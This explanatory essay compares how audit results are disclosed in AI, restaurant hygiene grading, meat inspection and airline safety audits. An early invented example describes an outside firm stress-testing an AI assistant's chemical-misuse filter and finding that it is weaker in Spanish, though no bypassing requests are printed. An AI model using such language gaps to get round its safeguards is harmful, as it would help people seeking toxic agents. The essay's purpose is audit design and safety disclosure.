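# Who gets to see audit results: public release, vetted access and disclosure tied to risk, from food and aviation to AI

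## What an audit report contains and who can be allowed to read it

An audit is a systematic check of whether an organisation, a product or a system meets a set of requirements, and it normally ends in a written report. Inspectors audit restaurant kitchens, accountants audit company books, and newer specialists audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Who may read the report varies widely. Some cities make restaurants post a grade where diners can see it. Anyone can look up which airlines are on the industry's safety audit register, but each airline decides who reads its report.

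The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to official examinations of accounts given aloud. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act and required directors to give investors audited financial statements. The law gave shareholders information about managers they could not watch at work, so modern auditing began with a rule about who must see the results.

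### Types of audit

An audit examines the product or conduct of a company, body or state, called here the audited party. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, distinguishes three types of audit by the auditor's relation to that party. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with a stake in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification firm or a regulator, examines it.

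*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from AI. A company's own AI ethics team does first-party work. A public agency conducts a second-party audit when it checks a product for bias as part of buying it. The US Food and Drug Administration conducts a third-party audit when it examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

First-party audits are for managers who want to know how their own organisation is doing, and second-party audits are for the customer who asked for them. Third-party audits often serve people who had no part in arranging them, such as patients or investors, and most arguments about access concern these audits. Readers cannot judge an audit's independence from the label "third-party" alone because, as Raji and colleagues point out, some people apply it to any hired consultant. They argue that if the audited party picks and pays the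 auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may work no differently from a self-audit.

### How an audit runs

In an invented example, a company called Brackwater sells Tern, an AI assistant for chemists, with a filter that should block requests for help making toxic agents. Brackwater hires an outside firm, Ostrey, to audit the filter.

Ostrey and Brackwater first agree on the audit's scope, meaning which version of Tern, which languages and which dates it covers. They also agree on the criteria, the requirements Ostrey will compare its evidence against. Here the criterion is Brackwater's public promise that the filter blocks at least 99% of prohibited requests. Ostrey then collects evidence by reading Brackwater's internal test records, interviewing engineers and sending Tern 2,000 prohibited requests, half in English and half in Spanish. The filter blocks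 985 of the English requests and 875 of the Spanish ones, a total of 1,860, or 93%.

Auditors produce findings by comparing evidence with criteria. In ISO's vocabulary a finding can be favorable or unfavorable, but in arguments about disclosure the word nearly always means a specific fault or departure from a standard. Auditors learn to divide a finding into standard parts, which Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists as criteria, condition, cause and effect. For Tern, the criterion is 99% and the condition is 93%. The cause is that Brackwater's engineers developed the filter almost entirely on English examples. The effect is that one in eight prohibited requests in Spanish gets through.

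Brackwater hears all this before anyone else does. In the public draft of its guidelines, ISO (2025) asks auditors to go through each fault with the audited party, confirm that the evidence is accurate, and record any remaining disagreement in the report. If the evidence points to an immediate and significant risk, the auditor reports it to the audited party without waiting for the audit to end.

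In the corrective action that follows, the audited party usually chooses the remedy and carries it out within an agreed time, and then someone verifies that it worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that the retest should check whether the repair has broken anything related, and that unresolved issues should stay visible in the record. So after Brackwater retrains its filter, Ostrey sends new Spanish requests and repeats the English ones.

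Weeks or months can pass between a finding and the verified repair, and until then the finding describes an unfixed flaw. Many regimes therefore allow a remediation window, a period in which the finding stays private so that the audited party can fix the flaw.

### Five layers of a report

ISO's draft list of contents for an audit report includes the objectives, scope, dates, criteria, findings with their evidence, conclusions and unresolved disagreements. It also includes a reminder that auditors look at samples, which may not be representative. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues would add an explicit statement of how much confidence an audit of an AI company supports. To decide who reads what, it is enough to divide the report into five layers, which are parts that its holder can release separately.

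| Report layer | In the Tern audit |
|---|---|
| Existence | Ostrey audited Brackwater's Tern between 2 and 27 March. |
| Scope | Ostrey tested version 4 of the filter, in English and Spanish, against the 99% promise. It did not test other languages or the version Brackwater's own staff use, and it did not see the filter's code. |
| Conclusion | The filter falls short of the promise. There is one major finding, and Ostrey recommends retraining on Spanish examples. |
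| Evidence | Block rates by language, the test method, extracts from Brackwater's internal test records, notes from interviews with engineers. |
| Harmful detail | The exact wording of the 140 requests that got through, and Tern's answers to them. |

Releasing one layer of an audit report without the adjacent layers can mislead readers. If Brackwater announces only that an audit took place, customers may assume that Tern passed. A conclusion can also mislead if it is released without the audit's scope. If Ostrey had tested only in English, it would have reported a block rate of 98.5%, half a percentage point below the promised rate, and nobody would have learned about the Spanish requests.

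Evidence and harmful detail are the hardest things to separate in an audit report. If an audit finds that an AI system's filter is weaker in Spanish, readers need that detail to judge the conclusion, but it also helps anyone who wants to get past the filter. The kind of sensitive material in a report depends largely on what the auditor examined. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which test what a system does, from process-oriented audits, which look at how a company governs and checks its own work. Evidence from a technology-oriented audit is more likely to double as instructions for misuse, while a process-oriented audit report contains many internal documents that a company would rather keep from competitors.

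The usual way to separate the layers of a report is redaction, the removal of passages before release. In *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the standards for audits of American government programmes, requires auditors who leave something out for confidentiality to disclose that they have done so and why. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices. One audit can produce both a public report and a limited-use report for the people who have to act on the recommendations. GAO gives detailed information about computer security as an example of material for the limited-use report.

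### The four choices every regime makes

The designer of an audit regime has to choose which layers to release, to whom, when, and who decides. A disclosure tier is a rule that gives a specific audience access to specific layers at a set time. For Tern, one tier might give Brackwater's board and a regulator all five layers as soon as Ostrey finishes. Another might give the public the existence, scope and conclusion once Ostrey has verified the repair, or after ninety days if the repair is late.

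*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of public disclosure for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. At the lowest level, the public is told nothing, not even that an assessment happened. The next level is a statement that it took place, followed by a summary of scope, findings, limitations and recommendations, and then a detailed report that adds methods and evidence. Each step up gives outsiders more to check but exposes the company to more risk. That risk matters when assessments are voluntary, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline. Charnock and colleagues still recommend the detailed report, at least every quarter.

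An audit report can go to selected readers, and different readers can get different versions. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, write about algorithms that decide matters such as loans and job applications. They call disclosure to the public the "gold standard", but note that the public includes competitors, people who would use the information to cheat, and many who could do nothing useful with, say, a redacted piece of code. For the most detailed material, they suggest disclosure to others who can act on the public's behalf: independent auditors, expert agencies, or the parties to a lawsuit under a court's protective order. They admit that any such intermediary may have interests of its own. Brundage and colleagues sort readers by need. Boards, senior executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, other employees and government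 bodies a lightly redacted one, and the public a standardised summary that the auditor attests is fair.

Timing matters more for AI audits than for most others because a company can change a model, or the software around it, at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion to expire when those conditions no longer apply. A long remediation window keeps flaws hidden from attackers, but it also leaves users without a warning, and by the time it closes the report may describe a version of the system that is no longer in use.

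Two widely applicable sets of guidance have opposite defaults on disclosure. ISO's draft bars auditors from disclosing anything to other parties without the explicit approval of the audit client (whoever asked for the audit) and, where appropriate, the audited party, unless the law requires disclosure. Brackwater is both client and audited party, so it could withhold approval. Auditors of US federal, state and local programmes work to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). GAO's *Report Distribution* requires them to make reports available to the public unless the terms of the engagement, a law or a regulation specifically limits distribution. Even then, a public-records law can open a limited-use report to anyone who asks.

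In private audits of AI, the audited company has often kept control of the results. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit, announced the results through its own public relations channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading them.

### Three models of disclosure

Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that regimes combine these choices in many ways. Three models describe most of these combinations, and a single regime can use more than one.

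Under public release, anyone may read the released layers without giving a name or a reason. The release can include the full report, published online. The least detailed common form is a public registry, which lists audited organisations, sometimes with a status or an expiry date.

Under vetted access, someone checks each reader's identity and purpose, and the reader agrees to conditions, typically confidentiality. The holder of the report keeps an access log, a record of who opened which document and when. A university deciding whether to let its students use Tern could read Ostrey's evidence this way. The log cannot stop readers from passing on what they learned, but it can help narrow down who leaked it.

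Risk-linked disclosure makes the amount released, or the audience for it, depend on how much harm the audited system could cause. If Tern only tidied laboratory inventories, a registry entry might be enough. But Tern might help someone make a poison, which gives the people who could be harmed a stronger claim to know whether the filter works and also makes the 140 successful requests more dangerous to print. A risk-linked rule therefore has to treat the layers separately, because releasing more of everything as risk rises would publish those requests, and releasing less of everything would hide the filter's failure.

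### Reasons for release and reasons against

The simplest reason to publish an audit report is to let people choose, so that a diner can avoid a dirty kitchen and a laboratory can buy a different assistant. Publication may also push the audited party to improve, since a company that expects customers to read about a fault has a motive to fix it first. Outsiders who can see the method and the evidence also have some chance of catching careless or lenient auditing, which is particularly useful when the audited party pays the auditor. Other organisations can learn from the report too. A rival of Brackwater's that reads about the Spanish requests will probably test its own filter in Spanish.

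But scores can mislead. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be 100% accurate under a civil liberties group's test method. That figure had no bearing on the lawsuits over how the company had obtained images of people's faces. Publishing also takes time and money, because someone has to write for outside readers, check every page for sensitive material and negotiate the redactions.

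Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves around outside assessors, and the prospect of a published report would presumably also make them more guarded. The main objection to releasing the harmful detail is that it could help attackers. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies already withhold parts of their own analyses of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse for this reason.

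Of the objections to disclosure, trade secrecy is the easiest for companies to raise and the hardest for outsiders to check. A report may well contain methods that a competitor would copy. But Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies can also claim secrecy to hide poor work, and that regulators should not take such claims at face value. They would have companies disclose some figures regardless, including error rates broken down by group, which reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat the system.

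## Food safety inspections: results published for everyone

Most people come across published audits through food inspections. Government inspectors visit a kitchen, usually unannounced, check it against a food safety code and record each violation. The restaurant does not choose its inspector, so one reason to doubt hired auditors does not apply. Jurisdictions differ mainly in how easily diners can see the results.

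The National Research Council's *Experience with Public Posting of Government Data* (2011), a chapter of a report by a US scientific advisory body, describes how access to restaurant inspection results varied between cities. In Pittsburgh, diners had to file a written request under a public-records law and could wait six months for a report. Restaurants in Atlanta and San Francisco had to keep the latest report and show it to customers who asked. Boston and Chicago put results in a searchable online database, while Los Angeles, New York and Toronto required restaurants to post a notice in the door or window. All of these results were public in principle, but only the posted notices reached people deciding outside a restaurant whether to go in.

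### From inspection to grade

Los Angeles County introduced its restaurant grade cards in January 1998. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the best-known study of the cards, describes how the county scored kitchens in the first year. Inspectors started at 100 and deducted a fixed number of points for each violation: five for food at the wrong temperature, five for badly washed utensils, three for evidence of cockroaches, and two for a working but dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter. The county closed a restaurant after two consecutive scores below 60, or for a severe problem such as an infestation.

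A kitchen with warm food, dirty forks and signs of cockroaches would therefore score 87 and get a B. If the owner cleaned only the forks, the kitchen would score 92 and get an A despite the warm food and signs of cockroaches.

County officials worried that a restaurant might display a low grade for months over faults it could fix in a day. Later in 1998 they let each owner request one extra inspection a year for $161. This reverses the usual remediation window, because the county publishes the finding before the owner fixes the fault and gets a better card.

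New York City began requiring restaurants to post their inspection results in July 2010, according to *What a Difference a Grade Makes* by Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues. Points count against a restaurant, and the food safety blog barfblog puts the cutoff for an A at 13 or fewer. A restaurant that misses an A on its first inspection is inspected again before it has to post a grade. An owner who disputes the second result can post a "Grade Pending" card until a hearing, so a bad grade takes longer to reach the public than it did in Los Angeles.

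The UK's Food Hygiene Rating Scheme covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Local authorities inspect food businesses, and the Food Standards Agency publishes their ratings online, on a scale from 0 to 5. barfblog's *Does food safety inspection disclosure work in the UK?* reproduces a statement in which the agency treats 3 or above as generally satisfactory and recommends eating at places that reach it. Inspectors score how staff handle food, the condition of the premises, and how well management keeps food safe. A poor score on any one of these caps the rating, however good the others are. The owner can appeal within 21 days, publish a reply beside the rating, or ask for a new visit after making repairs.

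In 2013, Wales began requiring businesses to display their rating at the premises, and Northern Ireland did the same in 2016. Display was still voluntary in England in 2025, although the Food Standards Agency had long wanted it to be compulsory there too.

Los Angeles County offered a partial test of whether this difference matters, because its rule did not bind the county's 88 incorporated cities until each adopted it. Until then, restaurants in those cities received the same grade cards but did not have to display them. Jin and Leslie found that an A raised revenue by 5.7% where display was compulsory and 3.3% where it was voluntary. In the voluntary cities, they could not distinguish the revenue effect of a B or a C from that of an A. Some economists would expect voluntary display to reveal nearly everything, because if customers assume the worst about any restaurant that shows no grade,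 every restaurant except the very worst gains by showing one. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers instead took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet, because they had heard on the news that display was compulsory. An English diner who sees no rating on the door could easily make a similar mistake.

### The dispute over Los Angeles

Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grade cards so quickly that Jin and Leslie could treat the change almost as an experiment. On three consecutive evenings in November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county's supervisors voted for grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Restaurants had little time to prepare, and each received its first card at its next inspection, on a date it did not choose.

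Jin and Leslie first examined inspection scores, which rose from an average of about 75 to 90 between 1996 and the end of 1998. Much of that rise had nothing to do with the cards. In July 1997 the county had dropped the inspector's overall impression from the score, which by itself added about eight points. After allowing for this and a smaller change in March 1998, they attributed 4.4 points to compulsory display and 3.25 to voluntary display. Every restaurant in the county got cards in the same year, so this estimate rests mostly on comparing scores before and after. It cannot fully separate the cards' effect from other influences on Los Angeles kitchens in those months, including the television report.

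The revenue analysis had a better comparison, because restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a control group. It used inspections matched to confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Customers evidently read the cards and acted on them, since under compulsory display revenue rose 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell 1% for those with a C.

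Neither result proves that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards were introduced, a striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors were overlooking a violation to avoid giving a restaurant a B, so they used hospital admissions as a measure that inspectors could not influence.

In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect, rose 2.9% in Los Angeles. Using monthly data from 1995 to 1999, Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant grade cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

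In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly 30 jurisdictions that adopted restaurant grading after the study came out in 2003. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the study's illness result in support of grading. Scholars of disclosure also treated restaurant grading as their model case of a simple public label that works.

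Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20% result with the original method, then added hospital admissions from 1983 to 2009, reported cases of the main foodborne diseases from 1990 to 2015, and salmonella cases back to 1964. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before grading, which was mostly not visible in the data from 1995 to 1999. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene. Salmonella then declined across Southern California while Los Angeles was introducing its grade cards.

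Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grading. In 1998 its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41%, from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people. The rate in Los Angeles fell by 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, though none had. The estimated effect there was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

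They also found a fault in the model. The intended comparison has three steps: take the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles minus the change elsewhere, do the same for other digestive disorders, and subtract the second result from the first. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison area, the average changes after January 1998, in logarithms of admissions, were these:

| Illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
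|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the lower difference from the upper one leaves an effect close to zero. But Jin and Leslie's equation had no term that let foodborne illness follow its own trend in the comparison area. It fitted a single trend of −0.05 to both illnesses there, the average of a fall in one and a rise in the other. As a result, foodborne illness appeared to fall by 0.15 more in Los Angeles than in the comparison area, and other disorders appeared to rise by 0.14 more. Together the two errors produce an apparent effect of −0.28, or about a quarter fewer admissions.

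Adding the missing term does not settle the matter alone, because the finding also depends on which counties and diseases are included in the comparison. When the comparison is the rest of California, the estimate for compulsory display shrinks from −0.31 to −0.20 but remains statistically distinguishable from zero. When Ho and colleagues also count campylobacter, a very common foodborne bacterium that the original study left out, the estimate shrinks to −0.10 and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

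Jin and Leslie (2019) replied by defending a narrower version of their conclusion. They wrote that hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles fell relative to central and Northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had begun in 1994, more than three years before the first card. Benefits spreading outward across a region of 55,000 square miles should also have appeared in Los Angeles first and elsewhere later, but the model found the same drop everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. Jin and Leslie's own figures make it hard to credit the cards with a drop that early, because restaurants had to wait for an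 inspection and had no card to display on about 85% of restaurant-days in that quarter.

The two sides now agree on more than their exchange suggests. Jin and Leslie accept that the results that include the missing term are more trustworthy, and that Los Angeles and its neighbours had similar hospital admissions even after grading began. The outbreak seems a much better explanation than the cards, and the 20% figure is not an established effect.

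Grading may still prevent some illness, but the effect would be hard to detect. Salmonella put an average of only 213 people a year in hospital in Los Angeles between 1995 and 1999, and one bad outbreak can dominate a year's figures. While planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle, Ho's team calculated that even a true 20% reduction would be hard to detect. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues say that designs strict enough to avoid false alarms lack the power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand.

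### Grade inflation and inconsistent inspectors

A posted grade makes an inspection matter more to the owner and also to the inspector, who has to deliver the grade in person. According to barfblog, the urban planning scholar Ben Wellington found that New York scores bunched at 13 points, the worst score that still earns an A. This matches the spike at 90 in Los Angeles.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades could not help diners choose between most restaurants, even if nearly every kitchen was clean. New York's scores varied more but were little more useful, because a good score did not meaningfully predict cleanliness at later inspections. Ho found no discernible fall in signs of foodborne illness after New York began posting letter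 grades, though the city had been posting them for only about two years.

Ho found that grading also led New York to move inspectors away from more serious health hazards to resolve disputes over grades. The right to a second inspection is fair to the individual restaurant, but each reinspection takes time that an inspector could spend at a more dangerous kitchen.

Inspection records on this scale are good evidence about whether grades are consistent and informative, but weaker evidence about hygiene itself, because the scores come from the inspectors whose reliability is in doubt. barfblog's *Make it mandatory* describes a British study that avoided this problem by comparing hygiene scores in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with microbiological contamination in food samples from the same businesses. The study found an association, so a score can be informative when trained inspectors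 follow a consistent procedure. The researchers' claim that better compliance would reduce illness came from a theoretical model.

Some American health departments have redesigned their grades to deal with these problems. Labbo, Gothard and colleagues interviewed officials from ten local programmes in 2021 for *A Qualitative Study of Restaurant Grading Systems*. One programme replaced letters with emoji, based each rating on the average of several inspections, and adjusted its thresholds by postal code because some inspectors mark more harshly than others. Another ranked restaurants within their risk category and updated the ranking every week, so a restaurant could fall without a new inspection if its competitors improved. Relative rankings are harder to inflate, since half the restaurants must always be in the bottom half, but a safe kitchen can look bad when its competitors do well.

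Ho recommends that cities publish detailed data on every inspection as well as the grades, so that researchers and journalists can check how well the system works and explain the results to consumers. New York did not disclose which type of inspection each record described, so Ho and his team had to write a program to work it out.

### Evidence from owners and health departments

Studies of Berlin looked at grading from the owner's side. Bavorova and Fietz (2014), in *Material and non-material motivation for compliance*, say that publishing results can influence a food business through both financial and other motives. They sent written questionnaires to businesses in Pankow, Lichtenberg and Marzahn-Hellersdorf, three Berlin districts that had run a compulsory pilot scheme known as the Pankow Smiley. In her doctoral thesis, *Die Gesetzestreue von Lebensmittelunternehmern und der potenzielle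 Einfluss von Transparenzsystemen*, Fietz (2020) concludes that, besides money, compliance seemed to depend decisively on whether owners accepted the law as right and whether they would feel ashamed if violations came to light.

If she is right, publication could improve a kitchen even if no customer changed restaurants. Unlike hospital statistics, a questionnaire can uncover such motives. But it relies on owners to report honestly how well they obey the law, and careless owners may be less likely to return it.

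Fietz also wrote that compulsory publication was not legally feasible in Germany at the time. Food Safety News' *Survey shows Germans want more transparent food controls* (2021) reports on a 2021 poll for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, in which 88% of respondents supported publishing results as smiley faces, traffic-light colours or something similar. Berlin had by then introduced a new "hygiene barometer", which the federation called a step in the right direction but insufficient.

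Evaluations in Britain and New York support the narrower claim that grading improves compliance with hygiene rules. In the UK, the Policy Studies Institute's evaluation, carried out between 2011 and 2014, found that the share of businesses rated 3 to 5 rose significantly after the scheme began. In New York, *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) reports better compliance after grading but no significant gain in restaurant revenue. Both evaluations measure compliance by inspectors' scores, so some of the improvement may come from more lenient scoring.

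Labbo and colleagues summarise the widest American evidence, a 2020 survey answered by 767 state and local inspection agencies. About 45% of the agencies used some kind of grade, and 23% used letters. Agencies that graded reported fewer outbreaks of foodborne illness and fewer salmonella cases on average than those that did not. Agencies using letters had fewer outbreaks per 1,000 establishments than those using other grades.

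The same survey suggests another explanation. Agencies that used grades also tended to inspect more often and have more food safety staff, either of which might prevent outbreaks without posted grades. The survey shows that the pattern holds across hundreds of places, which a study of one county cannot do. But it was taken at one moment, so it cannot show what happened when an agency adopted grading.

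### Meat plants and the records nobody requested

The Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture, inspects meat and poultry plants. For a long time, it published most of its results only as totals, and anyone who wanted a particular plant's records had to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law.

The service asked the National Research Council about the likely effects of posting plant-level records online. The council's report, *Public Release of Food Safety and Inspection Service Establishment-Specific Data* (2011), favoured the broadest possible release at the most detailed level, because readers can add up detailed figures but cannot break down totals. The committee expected plants to work harder to protect their brands and outside analysts to spot differences between inspectors. It admitted that nobody had definitively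 documented a public health gain from such a release, but cited restaurant grading as an encouraging precedent, eight years before Ho and colleagues published their re-analysis.

Industry representatives told the committee that readers would misunderstand the data. For example, companies and journalists regularly use the service's tests of ready-to-eat meat to estimate how common a germ is nationally, although the service runs the tests to enforce its rules and says the results are not such estimates. The committee added that a published violation may do lasting damage to a small company, while a large one can hire people to explain it. Foreign governments might also use a plant's test results as a reason to block its exports.

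Keeping the records off the internet also took staff time and money. The service handled about 500 records requests a year, which took some 20,000 staff hours and more than $500,000, or about 40 hours and $1,000 per request. Each answer went to one person, who did not have to share it.

American regulators also differed on when to publish. The Labor Department's wage inspectors posted cases only after all appeals had ended, which protects companies from the publication of mistaken findings. Its mine safety inspectors posted results even while a mine operator was contesting them, which warns miners while the warning can still help them.

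In 2016, the meat inspection service set out a plan to release data on individual plants. It has since posted each plant's test results for salmonella and listeria, a bacterium that can kill older people and newborns.

In July 2024 Boar's Head, a large maker of sliced meats, recalled more than seven million pounds of products after health officials traced a listeria outbreak to liverwurst from its plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The outbreak made 61 people ill, ten of whom died. Inspectors had written up 69 violations at the plant over about a year, describing mould, insects and blood on the floor. The public read those descriptions only in late August, after CBS News obtained them through a records request.

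Anyone could have asked for the Jarratt records earlier, but only someone who already suspected the plant would have had a reason to. With a published file, a supermarket's buyer could have sorted every supplier by number of violations and telephoned the worst ones, without suspecting any of them beforehand. The National Research Council had doubted that shoppers would trace a package back to a plant's inspection history, and thought that retailers, food companies and journalists would make more use of the data.

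Publication might not have prevented the deaths. The government had the records all along and let the plant keep running, so the failure lay partly with people who already had full access. An outsider would also learn little from the number 69 without knowing how many violations inspectors usually find at a plant of that size.

### When a public grade works

A grade helps people choose only if it means the same thing wherever they see it. San Diego's and New York's grades both fall short, because nearly every restaurant in San Diego gets an A, while New York's scores are erratic. Averaging several inspections and correcting for strict or lenient inspectors both help. Publishing the raw records also helps, because outsiders can then check whether an A from one inspector means the same as an A from another. Places that require companies to publish audits of AI hiring tools also need a common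 measure, so that a result means the same thing in every audit.

Readers must also be able to act on a grade when they see it. San Francisco diners once had to ask a restaurant for its report, but the city later worked with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores beside customer reviews. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants then fell 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A pop-up warning for the worst offenders cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn a second one. The information was already public, but Yelp put it on a page where people were choosing a restaurant. For a meat plant, the equivalent reader is a purchasing manager, who needs a downloadable file more than a letter grade on a door.

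Finally, the details must be safe to release. A restaurant report can go online almost whole because knowing that a kitchen stored its chicken too warm doesn't help anyone cause harm. Reports on meat plants can be more sensitive. The National Research Council warned that some describe a company's own production methods or contain information about protecting food from deliberate contamination, and it suggested redacting those passages. It also warned that readers might combine harmless-looking records to work out when and how the service takes its samples. A plant that knew the sampling days could clean thoroughly only on those days.

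## Airline safety audits: a public list and reports released by consent

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) is a trade association of more than 370 airlines, which account for about 85% of the world's air traffic. It runs a safety audit for airlines and publishes a list of those that have passed. The list doesn't include grades or findings. Anyone who wants to know what the auditors found at an airline has to ask, and the airline can refuse.

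A passenger therefore learns less about an airline than a Los Angeles diner learns about a restaurant. The main readers of the full reports are other airlines and regulators, who can use them instead of doing their own audits.

### What the auditors check

Task forces of airline experts drew up the first standards for the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2002 and 2003. There are now 916 standards, according to an IATA fact sheet (2026). They cover management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin, ground handling, cargo and security. IATA's members must be on the IOSA registry to keep their membership, and other airlines can apply. In May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of them non-members.

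IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024) sets out the programme's rules. IATA conducts every audit itself and normally plans at least 30 auditor-days for each. It bars auditors who have a financial interest in the airline, have relatives there or have advised it on matters within the audit's scope in the past two years. For each standard, the auditors check that the airline has a written procedure and that its staff follow it.

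These rules cover the independence of individual auditors, but IATA is still the airlines' own association, and each airline pays for its own audit. Someone who sees only the registry cannot tell how strict the auditors were.

IATA has also moved to audits that concentrate on each airline's main risks. Before a renewal, it ranks the standards as high, medium or low priority and shows the rankings only to the auditors. The manual gives no reason, but an airline that knew the rankings could prepare for the high-priority standards and neglect the rest. In 2025, 229 of these audits found on average twice as many departures from the standards as conventional audits did, although they covered fewer standards. An airline with a newer report may therefore look worse than one with an older report only because the audit method changed.

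The airline gets a preliminary summary of the findings at the closing meeting or immediately afterwards. It then has 45 days to agree a plan with IATA that identifies the root cause of each finding and permanently removes it. After the airline carries out the plan, IATA verifies the correction and records the evidence. For example, if dispatchers had missed their refresher training, IATA would need proof that they had since taken the course, and a new timetable would not be enough to close the finding. Auditors also record observations, which are departures from recommended practices that the airline does not have to correct.

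### Joining, staying on and leaving the registry

A new airline joins the registry only after it has closed every finding, which it must do within 12 months of the audit's closing meeting. Registration lasts 24 months from that same meeting, so an airline that takes 10 months to close its findings is registered for only 14. An airline that gives up before closing them all never appears on the registry, so the public cannot distinguish it from one that never applied.

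Renewal works differently because the airline stays on the list while it corrects the problems auditors found. Suppose its registration expires on 1 December, and the auditors hold their closing meeting on 4 June, the earliest date that lets the airline keep its usual renewal date. If findings are still open on 1 December but IATA accepts that there were extenuating circumstances, it can extend the deadline by up to 120 days, to 31 March. A note appears on the registry only then. Findings can thus stay open at a listed airline for almost ten months, and the public may see no sign of them for the first six.

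Between audits, an airline must tell IATA within 30 days about any accident or serious incident, sanctions by a regulator, a merger or serious financial trouble. IATA may respond with an extra audit, called a verification audit, at the airline's expense. It can also annotate the airline's registry entry. These are some of the annotations:

| Annotation | Reason | Does the airline keep its registered status? |
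|---|---|---|
| Provisional registration | IATA is still verifying circumstances that could affect the registration. | Yes |
| Verification audit | IATA has ordered an extra audit. | Yes |
| Interim corrective actions | At least one finding has only a temporary fix. | Yes |
| Extenuating circumstances | The airline has a later deadline for closing its findings. | Yes |
| Suspension | The airline is temporarily ineligible, for example because its regulator has suspended its operating certificate. | No |

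The annotations give few details. A passenger who reads that an airline has interim corrective actions cannot tell whether the temporary fix concerns cargo paperwork or pilot training. IATA can also register an airline but exclude a route, or another clearly defined part of its operations, that does not meet the standards. The manual has no standard annotation for these exclusions, although IATA can write a special one.

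An airline leaves the registry if it misses its final deadline, does not undergo a required audit or does not pay. If it disputes its removal, IATA must keep it on the list until the dispute process ends. IATA can add a note that a dispute is under way, much like New York's "Grade Pending" card, which also delays the publication of a bad grade.

### How one airline gets another's report

Suppose that Meridel wants to sell seats under its own flight numbers on flights operated by Corvane (both airlines are invented). This common arrangement is called a codeshare. Meridel's passengers would fly on Corvane's aircraft, so Meridel wants to read Corvane's audit report.

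Registered airlines make their requests through an online platform, IATA Connect, and other organisations fill in IATA's *IOSA Audit Report (IAR) and Extenuating Circumstances Questionnaire Request Form*. The form shows each step:

1. Meridel names the report it wants, gives its reason and says whether it intends to show the report to a regulator.
2. IATA sends the request to Corvane, which states whether it knows Meridel and whether it consents. The form has a space for comments but does not ask Corvane to justify a refusal.
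3. If Corvane consents, Meridel signs a non-disclosure agreement with IATA.
4. IATA opens the report to Meridel.

Corvane also decides whether IATA may let Meridel disclose the report to a regulator, and whether Meridel may hand over an unaltered copy. Corvane can therefore let Meridel read the report and still stop it from passing the report on.

The manual describes the report as Corvane's "sole and exclusive property", but this ownership mainly gives Corvane a veto over who else may read it. Corvane cannot publish the report and must keep its contents confidential, except where the law requires it to give a copy to its regulator or a court, in which case it must notify IATA. It may also show someone the report informally, as long as no copy leaves its possession.

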